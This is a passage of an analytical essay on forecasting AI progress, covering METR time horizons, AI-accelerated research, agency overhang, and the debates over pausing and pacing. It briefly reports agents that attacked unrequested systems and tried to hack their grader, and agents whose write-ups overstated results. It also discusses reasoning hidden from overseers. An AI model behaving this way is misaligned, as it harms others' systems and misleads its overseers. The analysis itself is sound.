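Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons were misleading even where METR could measure them. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison mixes different tasks and scoring methods, and some of the gap comes from extrapolating beyond what METR has measured. But METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and says its results match what a new hire could do, rather than someone who knows the project. The horizons are more useful for judging how fast agents are improving than for deciding which jobs they can do.

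### Jumps that a smooth curve can hide

An average over many tasks can rise smoothly even if each ability arrives abruptly. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If later models gain a few dozen separate skills in different months, the model may go from always failing to always succeeding on each of these failed tasks while the average still rises smoothly. A jump in one important skill, such as finding security flaws, could therefore go unnoticed in the average.

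The time-horizon scale can also hide jumps, because doubling from one minute to two may take much more or much less improvement than doubling from one hour to two. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks. A slight improvement could raise an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, would require far more. Models passed through the easier range mostly in 2023 and 2024 and the harder one in 2025. Underlying improvement was therefore probably slower in the earlier period and faster in the later one than the horizons implied, so progress may have accelerated more sharply than METR's doubling times suggest.

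Measurement error could hide a twofold or threefold jump in either direction. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for variation in people's completion times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a single horizon by a factor of 2.3. The long-run trend is therefore solid, even though any one step in it is uncertain. A jump from minutes to a whole day would still have been obvious.

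The curve also shows only released models, on the dates companies chose to release them. An internal model could jump ahead months before anyone outside measures it, and if the company releases weaker versions first, the public record may never show the jump.

Cotra raises a different possibility, that steady growth in the length of tasks agents can do could reach a point beyond which length stops mattering. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one bug, but they can split a month-long software project fairly well, and a year-long one can nearly always be split. Once agents can reliably do about two weeks of work, some could act as managers and divide a large project among the others, and the group might keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.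 But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, and developers are already experimenting with groups of them.

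## How a jump would change the forecast date of advanced AI

Forecasters often predict when AI will reach a milestone by extending the trend in time horizons. Suppose the best agent has a horizon of H today, the milestone requires a horizon of M, and horizons double every T days. The wait is then T × log₂(M/H) days. A sudden gain that multiplies the horizon by k removes log₂ k doublings from the wait, so it brings the date forward by T × log₂ k days.

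### What one jump is worth

METR estimates that agents' time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, an eightfold gain equals three doublings, or 393 days of progress. A horizon of 12 hours, for example, would take about 498 days to grow to 167 hours, or one working month. An eightfold gain would raise it to 96 hours at once, and the rest of the growth would take 105 days.

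The time saved is the same however demanding the milestone is, which is useful because people disagree about where to set it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If none would, the formula does not apply. The time saved does depend on how fast horizons are growing. The same eightfold gain saves 591 days if horizons double every 197 days, but only 267 if they double every 89, because the faster trend would have reached that gain sooner without the jump.

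A change that shortens T works differently, since it saves time on every doubling still to come.

| Doublings still needed | Wait at 131 days per doubling | Wait after an eightfold gain | Wait if doublings take 89 days instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 393 days | None | 267 days |
| 5 | 655 days | 262 days | 445 days |
| 10 | 1,310 days | 917 days | 890 days |
| 15 | 1,965 days | 1,572 days | 1,335 days |

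The jump saves more time when the milestone is near, and the faster trend saves more once it is over nine doublings away.

It can be hard to tell at first whether a jump is a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks at Anthropic's scores for both on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The scores had been rising in a straight line at 15.7 points a year, then went from about 153 to about 161 between the two models. At the earlier rate, that gain should have taken six months, so Mythos Preview was about four months early. But a line fitted from Opus 4.6 onwards rises 67.4 points a year, more than four times as fast, and two models are too few to show whether the trend has changed. If Mythos Preview was a one-off, a milestone five years away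 on the old trend moves four months closer. If it was the start of a new trend, the same milestone is only 14 months away.

The arrival of reasoning models seems to have brought both a jump in capability and faster improvement afterward. Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve on data from four capability measures. On three of the four, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, though, so even in hindsight it is uncertain how much of the gain came from a jump and how much from faster improvement.

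### A breakthrough that may never come

The formula applies only if the jump happens. A forecaster who is unsure whether it will can treat it as a random event with a constant rate of λ per year. If the milestone is τ years away on the trend and a jump would reach it immediately, the chance of reaching it early is 1 − e^(−λτ), and the average wait for the milestone is that chance divided by λ.

If the milestone is five years away and breakthroughs occur at a rate of 0.1 a year, there is a 39% chance that the milestone comes early, and the average wait falls from 5 years to about 3.9. The median wait stays at five years because in most cases no breakthrough comes first. It falls only if the rate exceeds about 0.14 a year, which makes an early arrival more likely than not.

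| Breakthroughs per year | Chance of early arrival | Average wait | Median wait | Chance of arrival in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 4.8 years | 5 years | 2% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4.4 years | 5 years | 5% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 3.9 years | 5 years | 10% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 18% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 1.8 years | 1.4 years | 39% |

Two forecasters can therefore publish the same median and still disagree widely about the risk. One who puts the yearly rate of jumps at 0.02 sees a 2% chance of a jump within a year, while one who puts it at 0.1 sees a 10% chance. Anyone deciding how soon to have safeguards ready needs to know which rate is right, and can't work that out from the median.

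The assumption that the breakthrough would achieve the milestone immediately is strong. If the breakthrough produces only an eightfold gain, the chance that the milestone arrives early is still 39%, but it can arrive at most 393 days early, and the average wait falls only to about 4.6 years.

The rate is mostly a guess. The ten large jumps that AI Impacts found would imply a rate of about 0.003 a year for a typical technology, or a chance of just over 1% in five years. AI has had three famous advances since 2012 (AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models), or about 0.2 a year, but none of them suddenly moved AI as a whole five years ahead. A rate of 0.1 a year for jumps that large is well above what either record supports. A forecaster would need a specific reason to believe it, such as Byrnes's argument that the brain uses a much better learning method that nobody has yet found.

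### Counting the same breakthrough twice

The main objection to this exercise is that the trend already includes those three advances. METR's time horizons since 2023 reflect reasoning models, better scaffolds and whatever else developers found.

One doubling every 131 days gives about 8.4 doublings in three years. If a single breakthrough supplied three of them, ordinary work supplied the other 5.4, or one every 204 days. A forecaster who expects a similar breakthrough in the next three years can either add three doublings to the 204-day pace or keep the 131-day pace, which already includes them. Adding them to the 131-day pace would count the breakthrough twice and give 11.4 doublings, or one every 96 days.

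The record may be too short to include a rarer, larger breakthrough. METR's data go back about seven years, to GPT-2. If such breakthroughs happen at a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of seeing none in seven years is 70%, and at 0.1 a year it is still 50%. A smooth record is therefore only weak evidence against such a breakthrough, though it isn't evidence for one either. Forecasters should add to the trend only the part of the gain that exceeds it.

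The reply works well for Byrnes, who expects a kind of learning that no language model has used, but less well for the parts Herd thinks are missing. Developers have been adding memory, planning and self-checking to agents for years, so the trend already includes much of the improvement those parts bring. A new memory system would have to be far better than earlier ones to count as an addition to the trend.

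Extending the 89-day pace since 2024 can also mislead, because it assumes that advances as useful as reasoning models will keep arriving. If part of that pace came from a one-off step, the forecast would wrongly project a single gain as continuing growth.

### When agents speed up the research

Better agents could also shrink T by helping with AI research. That research produces better agents, and each improvement may arrive sooner than the last.

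If every doubling made the next one 10% quicker, ten doublings would take 853 days rather than 1,310. An eightfold jump at the start would then save only 355 days instead of 393, because the agents would have completed the skipped doublings faster without it. Feedback makes the jump save more time only if the jump supplies what was limiting research. Agents that could write code but couldn't judge which experiments mattered might speed up research only a little. Giving them that judgment could start a feedback loop that was not visible in the earlier trend.

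Evidence that agents speed up technical work is fairly recent. In METR's trials, early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports new data suggesting that later models speed developers up materially. The size of the effect is hard to measure because some developers refused to join the trial, or withheld some tasks, when they expected AI to help. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the speed-up in research engineering rose from about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 to about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later.

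METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most thorough attempt to measure the effect on progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

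Doubling the pace of progress would bring a distant milestone forward by more than almost any one-off jump would. A milestone five years away would arrive in two and a half years. At 131 days per doubling, a one-off gain would have to be about 125-fold to save as much time.

The 1.9 figure warrants caution for several reasons. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up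 in late 2025, but it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain about how to combine it.

Outsiders may also learn late that the pace has increased. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's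 early warning threshold.

OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Under Ord's half-life model, their time horizon on this work grew about 1.9-fold in those seven months, doubling roughly every 230 days. That is much slower than METR's trend, although researchers probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI still says that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted by Udinmwen).

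Epoch AI tested whether agents can invent a new method, the step that matters most for a breakthrough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could run their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated their results.

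Epoch's test was hard. A published method is a success picked from many attempts, most of which nobody hears about, and a good human researcher with the same budget might also have failed. The test also covered only one method. Still, the result is consistent with where agents do well. METR based its view that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward partly on a speedrun task, in which the aim is to train a small language model as quickly as possible. That task has a fixed goal and a score for every change, whereas the agents in Epoch's test had to find the idea themselves.

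The evidence suggests that AI is shortening T but has not yet produced large breakthroughs itself. It may still make them more likely by letting people try more ideas. If the rate of large breakthroughs rose from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, the chance of reaching the five-year milestone early would rise from 39% to 63%.

### Waiting for experiments

People who expect this feedback to stay weak usually argue that experiments need chips. Researchers have to test a new training method in trial runs, and the largest of these occupy thousands of chips for weeks. An agent that thinks ten times as fast as a person still has to wait just as long for the results.

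If a project spends a share w of its time waiting for experiments, and agents speed up the rest by a factor of a, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(w + (1 − w)/a). When half the time is spent waiting, agents that work ten times as fast speed up the project by a factor of about 1.8, and even infinitely fast agents could only double its speed.

The same reasoning applies to any part of research that agents can't speed up. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the research speed-up at Anthropic from an eightfold rise in the company's code output. Readers of his note pointed out that if half of a researcher's work isn't coding, and coding can't replace it, then no coding speed-up should more than double the output of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work limits output less than this assumes or that much of the new code is worth little. To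 illustrate the second possibility, one reader described a team that can test many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. OpenAI similarly warned in September that research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress probably lags behind measures of activity.

One reply is that agents can get more out of each experiment. They can catch a bug before a run starts, stop a failing run early, or show that a smaller test would answer the question. If agents halved the waiting time in the example, the maximum speed-up would rise from twofold to fourfold. METR's findings are also evidence against a tight limit, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. But they don't show that a fivefold or tenfold speed-up is possible on the same chips.

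Another reply is that better agents earn money, which can buy more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold a year in early 2026. But as Todd explains, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company speeds up. Even with more revenue, AI companies can't buy chips that haven't been made yet.

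The limit probably matters most for major new designs. Agents can test thousands of small changes on small models, but the transformer's advantage grew with scale, and the full benefit of such a design appears only in an expensive training run. Feedback may therefore speed up small, steady improvements more than rare breakthroughs.

### How the AI Futures Project treats breakthroughs

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecast much earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past pace. That agrees with METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, their own model had given progress a less than 4% chance of reaching this pace by November, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo,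 the group's most bullish author.

They used six methods to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially.

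| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI companies' staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
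| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full feedback model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

None of the six forecasts includes a separate chance of a sudden breakthrough, like the rate λ above. Four extend a trend, and two add feedback from automation. The slope of the trend already reflects past breakthroughs, and the forecasts assume that future ones will be similar. This avoids counting breakthroughs twice but leaves out rare, large ones.

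Leaving out the chance of a breakthrough makes little difference to a date this close. If the milestone is one year away on the trend, a breakthrough rate of 0.1 a year gives a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and shortens the average wait by 18 days. The pace of progress matters far more. Two years of work at the old pace takes 14 months at 1.7 times that pace and 18 months at 1.3 times, the low end of the range METR said would not surprise it.

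The group's earlier revisions also came largely from changes in the assumed pace of progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the assumed doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, which was one reason Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Ten doublings would take 10 to 15 months less at the new pace. The pace has been hard to judge. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the speed their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, the group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario.

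Such a forecast could also be too early if the milestone depends on a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet. If Byrnes or Ruthenis is right, today's designs will stall before they can replace the best researchers, and a new idea will be necessary rather than just a shortcut. A forecaster might give the trend a 70% chance of reaching the milestone in one year, and assume that otherwise it will take a breakthrough, which arrives at the same rate of 0.1 a year. The median wait would still be one year, but the average would be about 3.7 years, and there would be an 18% chance of waiting more than five years.

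## Whether to close the gap early or hold agents back

Someone who believes in an agency overhang could try to shrink it by building better agents now, while models are still fairly weak. The alternative is to stop improving the models, so that later agents have less unused ability to draw on. People who worried about the overhang disagreed about which approach was safer.

In *The Agency Overhang*, Ladish argued that companies should stop training more powerful language models, because every stronger model widens the gap and makes a large jump more likely. Researchers would use the pause to study agents built on weak models such as GPT-3 and learn how their goals form. They would move on to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 only when they could show that they understood those agents. Ladish opposed rushing to build agents to use up the overhang, because he thought an agent based on GPT-4 could already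 be dangerous. He also wanted researchers to keep results about agents' abilities private.

Paul Christiano, whose research group had set up the team that became METR, argued in July 2023 for publishing such results, even if this sped up work on agents. He had two reasons for thinking better language-model agents were neutral or perhaps good for safety.

The first argument for closing the gap early was that neglected improvements accumulate. If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, many cheap improvements to agents remain, and companies will make them all at once when they later spend more. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by about half a day later. He also guessed that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. By those estimates the trade breaks even, because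 half a day at double value makes up for the day lost. If early work slowed later progress by only a fifth of a day, a later day of safety research would have to be worth five times as much to break even. Christiano was therefore hesitant about speeding up agents on purpose.

His second reason was that agents like Auto-GPT work in steps that people can read. The model proposes each action in ordinary language, guided by what a person would consider sensible, and an overseer can step in. With good scaffolds, people could also get the same usefulness from a weaker model, which is less likely to deceive them.

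Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, was more worried about planning tools that an agent could use. Improving such a tool can help an agent more than a person. Suppose a person plans at a level of 100, and safety research improves a tool from 90 to 110. The person gains 10 points by switching to the tool, while an agent that already relied on it gains 20. In 2024, Larks tentatively suggested speeding up agents and slowing down the tools, so that the first agents arrive before there is much for them to use. The opposite policy would be to ban agents and promote the tools, but Larks expected researchers to build agents anyway.

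This advice works only if agents and planning tools are separate programs. By 2025 they were mostly the same models, and the reinforcement learning that improved a model's reasoning could also make it a better agent, so developers could hardly speed up one while slowing down the other.

Companies didn't follow Ladish's advice either. They trained stronger models, built agents on them and sold both to the public. The gap narrowed over many releases. This is roughly what one would expect from Christiano's tinder argument when companies invest steadily in agents, but it doesn't prove that the early work prevented a jump.

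In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a reason to doubt that Ladish's programme would have taught researchers much. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents, and Amodei compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His company was training and selling such models at the time, so he had an interest in that conclusion. But today's agents have exposed problems that a chatbot could not. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

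The damage was minimal, and the incident helped persuade Amodei that AI development should slow down. This is the kind of early warning Christiano hoped weak agents would give. It may leave little time to act, since Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. The incident also counts against Christiano's forecast that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

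### Whether agents would keep reasoning in readable steps

The most serious objection under Christiano's post came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka agreed that publishing results was probably good overall, but expected developers to train agents end to end, by giving the model a whole task in a complicated environment, rewarding the result, and leaving the model to work out the steps. Such an agent might do much of its planning internally, where nobody could check it. Habryka also knew of almost no task on which dividing the work among several model calls beat a good prompt. Another commenter cited Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, whose creators had shown that the separate parts of its scaffold helped. Habryka accepted the example but suspected a company like OpenAI would get further with reinforcement learning and only a simple scaffold.

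Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make at most a marginal difference to performance. He offered to bet that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools. He also predicted that even models trained end to end would write steps that people could follow at least superficially.

Habryka's view of training was closer than Christiano's to what developers did in 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek, for example, let R1-Zero find its own way to correct answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pre-training but had capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Christiano had preferred training in which an overseer judges each proposed action without waiting to see its consequences. Rewarding the final answer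 gives a model more freedom to find methods that an overseer would reject.

Christiano was closer on how the agents would work. Models gained a great deal from written reasoning and tools, as he had offered to bet. Their steps have remained largely readable so far, though a readable explanation may not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable could soon mean accepting worse performance. In 2023, getting a model to write out its reasoning was also the best way to improve it, so safety and performance favoured the same design. Looped models and other designs that reason in internal states could change that. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists avoiding "neuralese", its term for such hidden reasoning, among the safeguards that reduce how much a developer can achieve with its resources. Christiano's second reason would then hold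 only for companies willing to accept slower progress, or for all companies if a rule required readable reasoning.

Another commenter thought the case for experimenting with agents depended on what others would do anyway. Testing a dangerous design in a controlled setting is clearly useful if somebody is about to release it. Building a better version that nobody else would have tried, or building one much sooner than others would have, is harder to justify. The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because researchers rarely know what others are about to try.

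Evaluators have published results on models' abilities, in line with Christiano's view. He guessed, very roughly, that the benefits of sharing this information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI progress. Many forecasts now rely on METR's public time horizons, and people could not have tracked the narrowing gap nearly as well if evaluators had kept such results private.

### What would build up during a pause

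A common objection to a pause like Ladish's is that it would create an overhang of its own. Chips would keep improving while companies were forbidden to train larger models, and when the ban ended, somebody could train a far larger model straight away. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) finds that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or companies find a way round it, and if they can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

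What accumulates also depends on what the rule stops.

| What the rule stops | What keeps building up | Who could use it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, training methods and ideas for new designs | Companies with the largest clusters |
| Work on agents, but not on stronger models | Knowledge and skill inside the models | Anyone who can fine-tune a strong model or write a scaffold for it |
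| Public release | Stronger internal models | The companies that trained them |
| All research on AI capabilities | Mainly chips, probably more slowly | Whoever restarts first, or anyone the rule did not cover |

A ban on agents alone would enlarge an agency overhang. A limit on large training runs, which Ladish proposed, would probably shrink it, because developers could keep improving scaffolds and post-training while the base models stayed the same. But the limit would add to the hardware overhang.

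How long a pause delays dangerous AI depends on the size of the rebound afterward. Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level in three years at a steady pace, and a two-year pause begins today. If companies recover none of the lost progress, they reach that level in year five. If they recover half of it as soon as the pause ends, they reach it in year four. If they recover all of it within six months of the pause ending, they reach it in year three, as they would have without a pause.

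Even a complete rebound therefore doesn't make the danger arrive sooner. But it compresses two and a half years of progress into six months, which leaves safety researchers much less time with each new generation of models. That is a loss if they learn most from the strongest models, as Christiano and many opponents of a pause believe.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023, calls the rebound a second-order effect because it matters only for how much of the pause's direct benefit, delay, it cancels. A pause would be harmful overall only if the rebound were nearly complete and very fast. If the last stretch before superintelligence would take only a couple of years anyway, the rebound would greatly reduce research time only if companies used up the overhang within months.

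The essay argues that they probably couldn't, because a pause would also reduce spending on chips, research and staff, and companies would miss the experience gained from intermediate steps. AI Impacts notes that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. AI products also provide the money and research help that make the next models possible.

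This reply depends on how broad the pause is. If a rule limited only the largest training runs, companies would still need chips to serve their customers, so chip production might hardly slow. That is more plausible in 2026 than it was in 2023, because demand for tokens is now growing faster than supply. Research on training methods could also continue on smaller models.

Other technologies offer little evidence for a large rebound. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs for technologies that jumped back to their old trend after an outside event had held them back, and found no good match. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled when the Second World War began. Engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars in 1963, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it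 didn't quite regain its earlier trend.

Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved without demand from them. But AI companies buy a large share of the chips they depend on, and a broad pause would reduce the demand that pays for better ones. The survey is decent evidence that rebounds are uncommon, but few of its technologies went through a deliberate pause followed by a full restart, so it can't rule out a rebound for AI.

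### The 2026 debate over pacing

By the summer of 2026, the debate had largely moved from pausing AI development to "pacing" it, or choosing how fast it proceeds. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Amodei backed pacing in September, but not a halt to training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

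*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then seeking an agreement with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China would allow. According to Semafor, AI 2040, the plan the AI Futures Project published in the summer, also proposes that the two countries cooperate on a temporary pause.

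Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that stopping and later resuming in a worse position would be a "blunder". Leicht distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. The last kind deals directly with the rebound after a pause, since a company that had saved up chips or ideas could still use them only gradually. In 2023, AI Impacts suggested a similar rule, a ceiling on training compute that rises slowly instead of expiring. Both approaches fail if a government suddenly repeals the rule.

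Input limits are easier to measure but also easier to reverse. Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, let an auditor check the figures, and move chips from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. But companies would still have the chips and could reassign them within about a week, so one that left the scheme could quickly return to its old pace. Larsen and Dean want governments to spend the year setting up something more durable.

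OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, under which developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than a set level. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges one of the gaps in his proposal, that it ignores advances outside pre-training. According to Lorica, Anthropic replied that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and spend the time finding better ways to train. More reinforcement learning would draw out ability that existing models already have, and the better training methods would be ready to use when the limit rose.

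For the United States, the worry about who uses an overhang is mostly about China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research, and that a research slowdown would not remove that compute advantage. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy and weaker algorithms to steal. These are reasons to think the US could slow down and stay ahead of China, but they assume that export controls on chips continue to work.

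Thompson (2026), who rejects the safety case for pacing, reverses the overhang argument in *Frontier Overhangs* by claiming that rapid improvement in models creates overhangs, so a slowdown would shrink them and also happen to suit the leading companies. Thompson is partly concerned with slow adoption, but the same logic applies to agency. If base models don't improve for a year, agent developers have time to catch up with them. A slowdown can therefore reduce the unused ability in models while increasing the supply of unused chips and training methods.

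### What a passed safety test leaves open

Latent ability also makes safety tests less reliable. A company may test a model with the best scaffold and fine-tuning it knows, find nothing dangerous and release it. Six months later, a new technique may make the same model much more capable.

A company that runs the model on its own computers can test it again, add safeguards or withdraw it. If it has published the weights (the model's parameters), it can do none of this for the copies other people hold. Those people can apply each new technique themselves, usually at little cost.

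Companies can allow for later gains from fine-tuning and new tools by leaving a margin, retesting, or both. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, did both. It measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic aimed to set its warning thresholds far enough below the dangerous level to leave a sixfold margin. It also committed to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch such gains. An October 2024 revision allowed six months' worth of these gains to accumulate before a full new assessment.

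A single technique could use up a sixfold margin before the next scheduled test. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training alone was about tenfold.

The longer it takes before anybody can restrict a model in response to a new result, the larger the margin the model needs. If better elicitation is worth a factor of g in training compute each year, and nobody can restrict the model for t years, the margin has to be at least gᵗ. Suppose g is 3. A company that retests its own model every three months needs a margin of only about 1.3, but published weights need a margin of 9 if people use them for two years and 81 if people use them for four. Holding g constant probably overstates the later gains, since the easy improvements to a fixed model run out. A developer should still require a much lower test score before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a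 service.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 also includes a threshold for the speed of research. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when its capabilities progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and research automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as implying that the company had already crossed it. METR's estimate was close to two but had a wide interval, so it could hardly establish on its own whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A company that wanted a margin would have to act at a lower figure, such as 1.5, before it was sure that its progress had doubled in speed.

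More frequent testing would help too. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He also wants the law to require testing and auditing across the industry. Such evaluators could try a new training method on an existing model soon after the company discovers it. They could not examine how people who download published weights retrain them, so before publishing any, a developer would need to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks and measure how well it performs.
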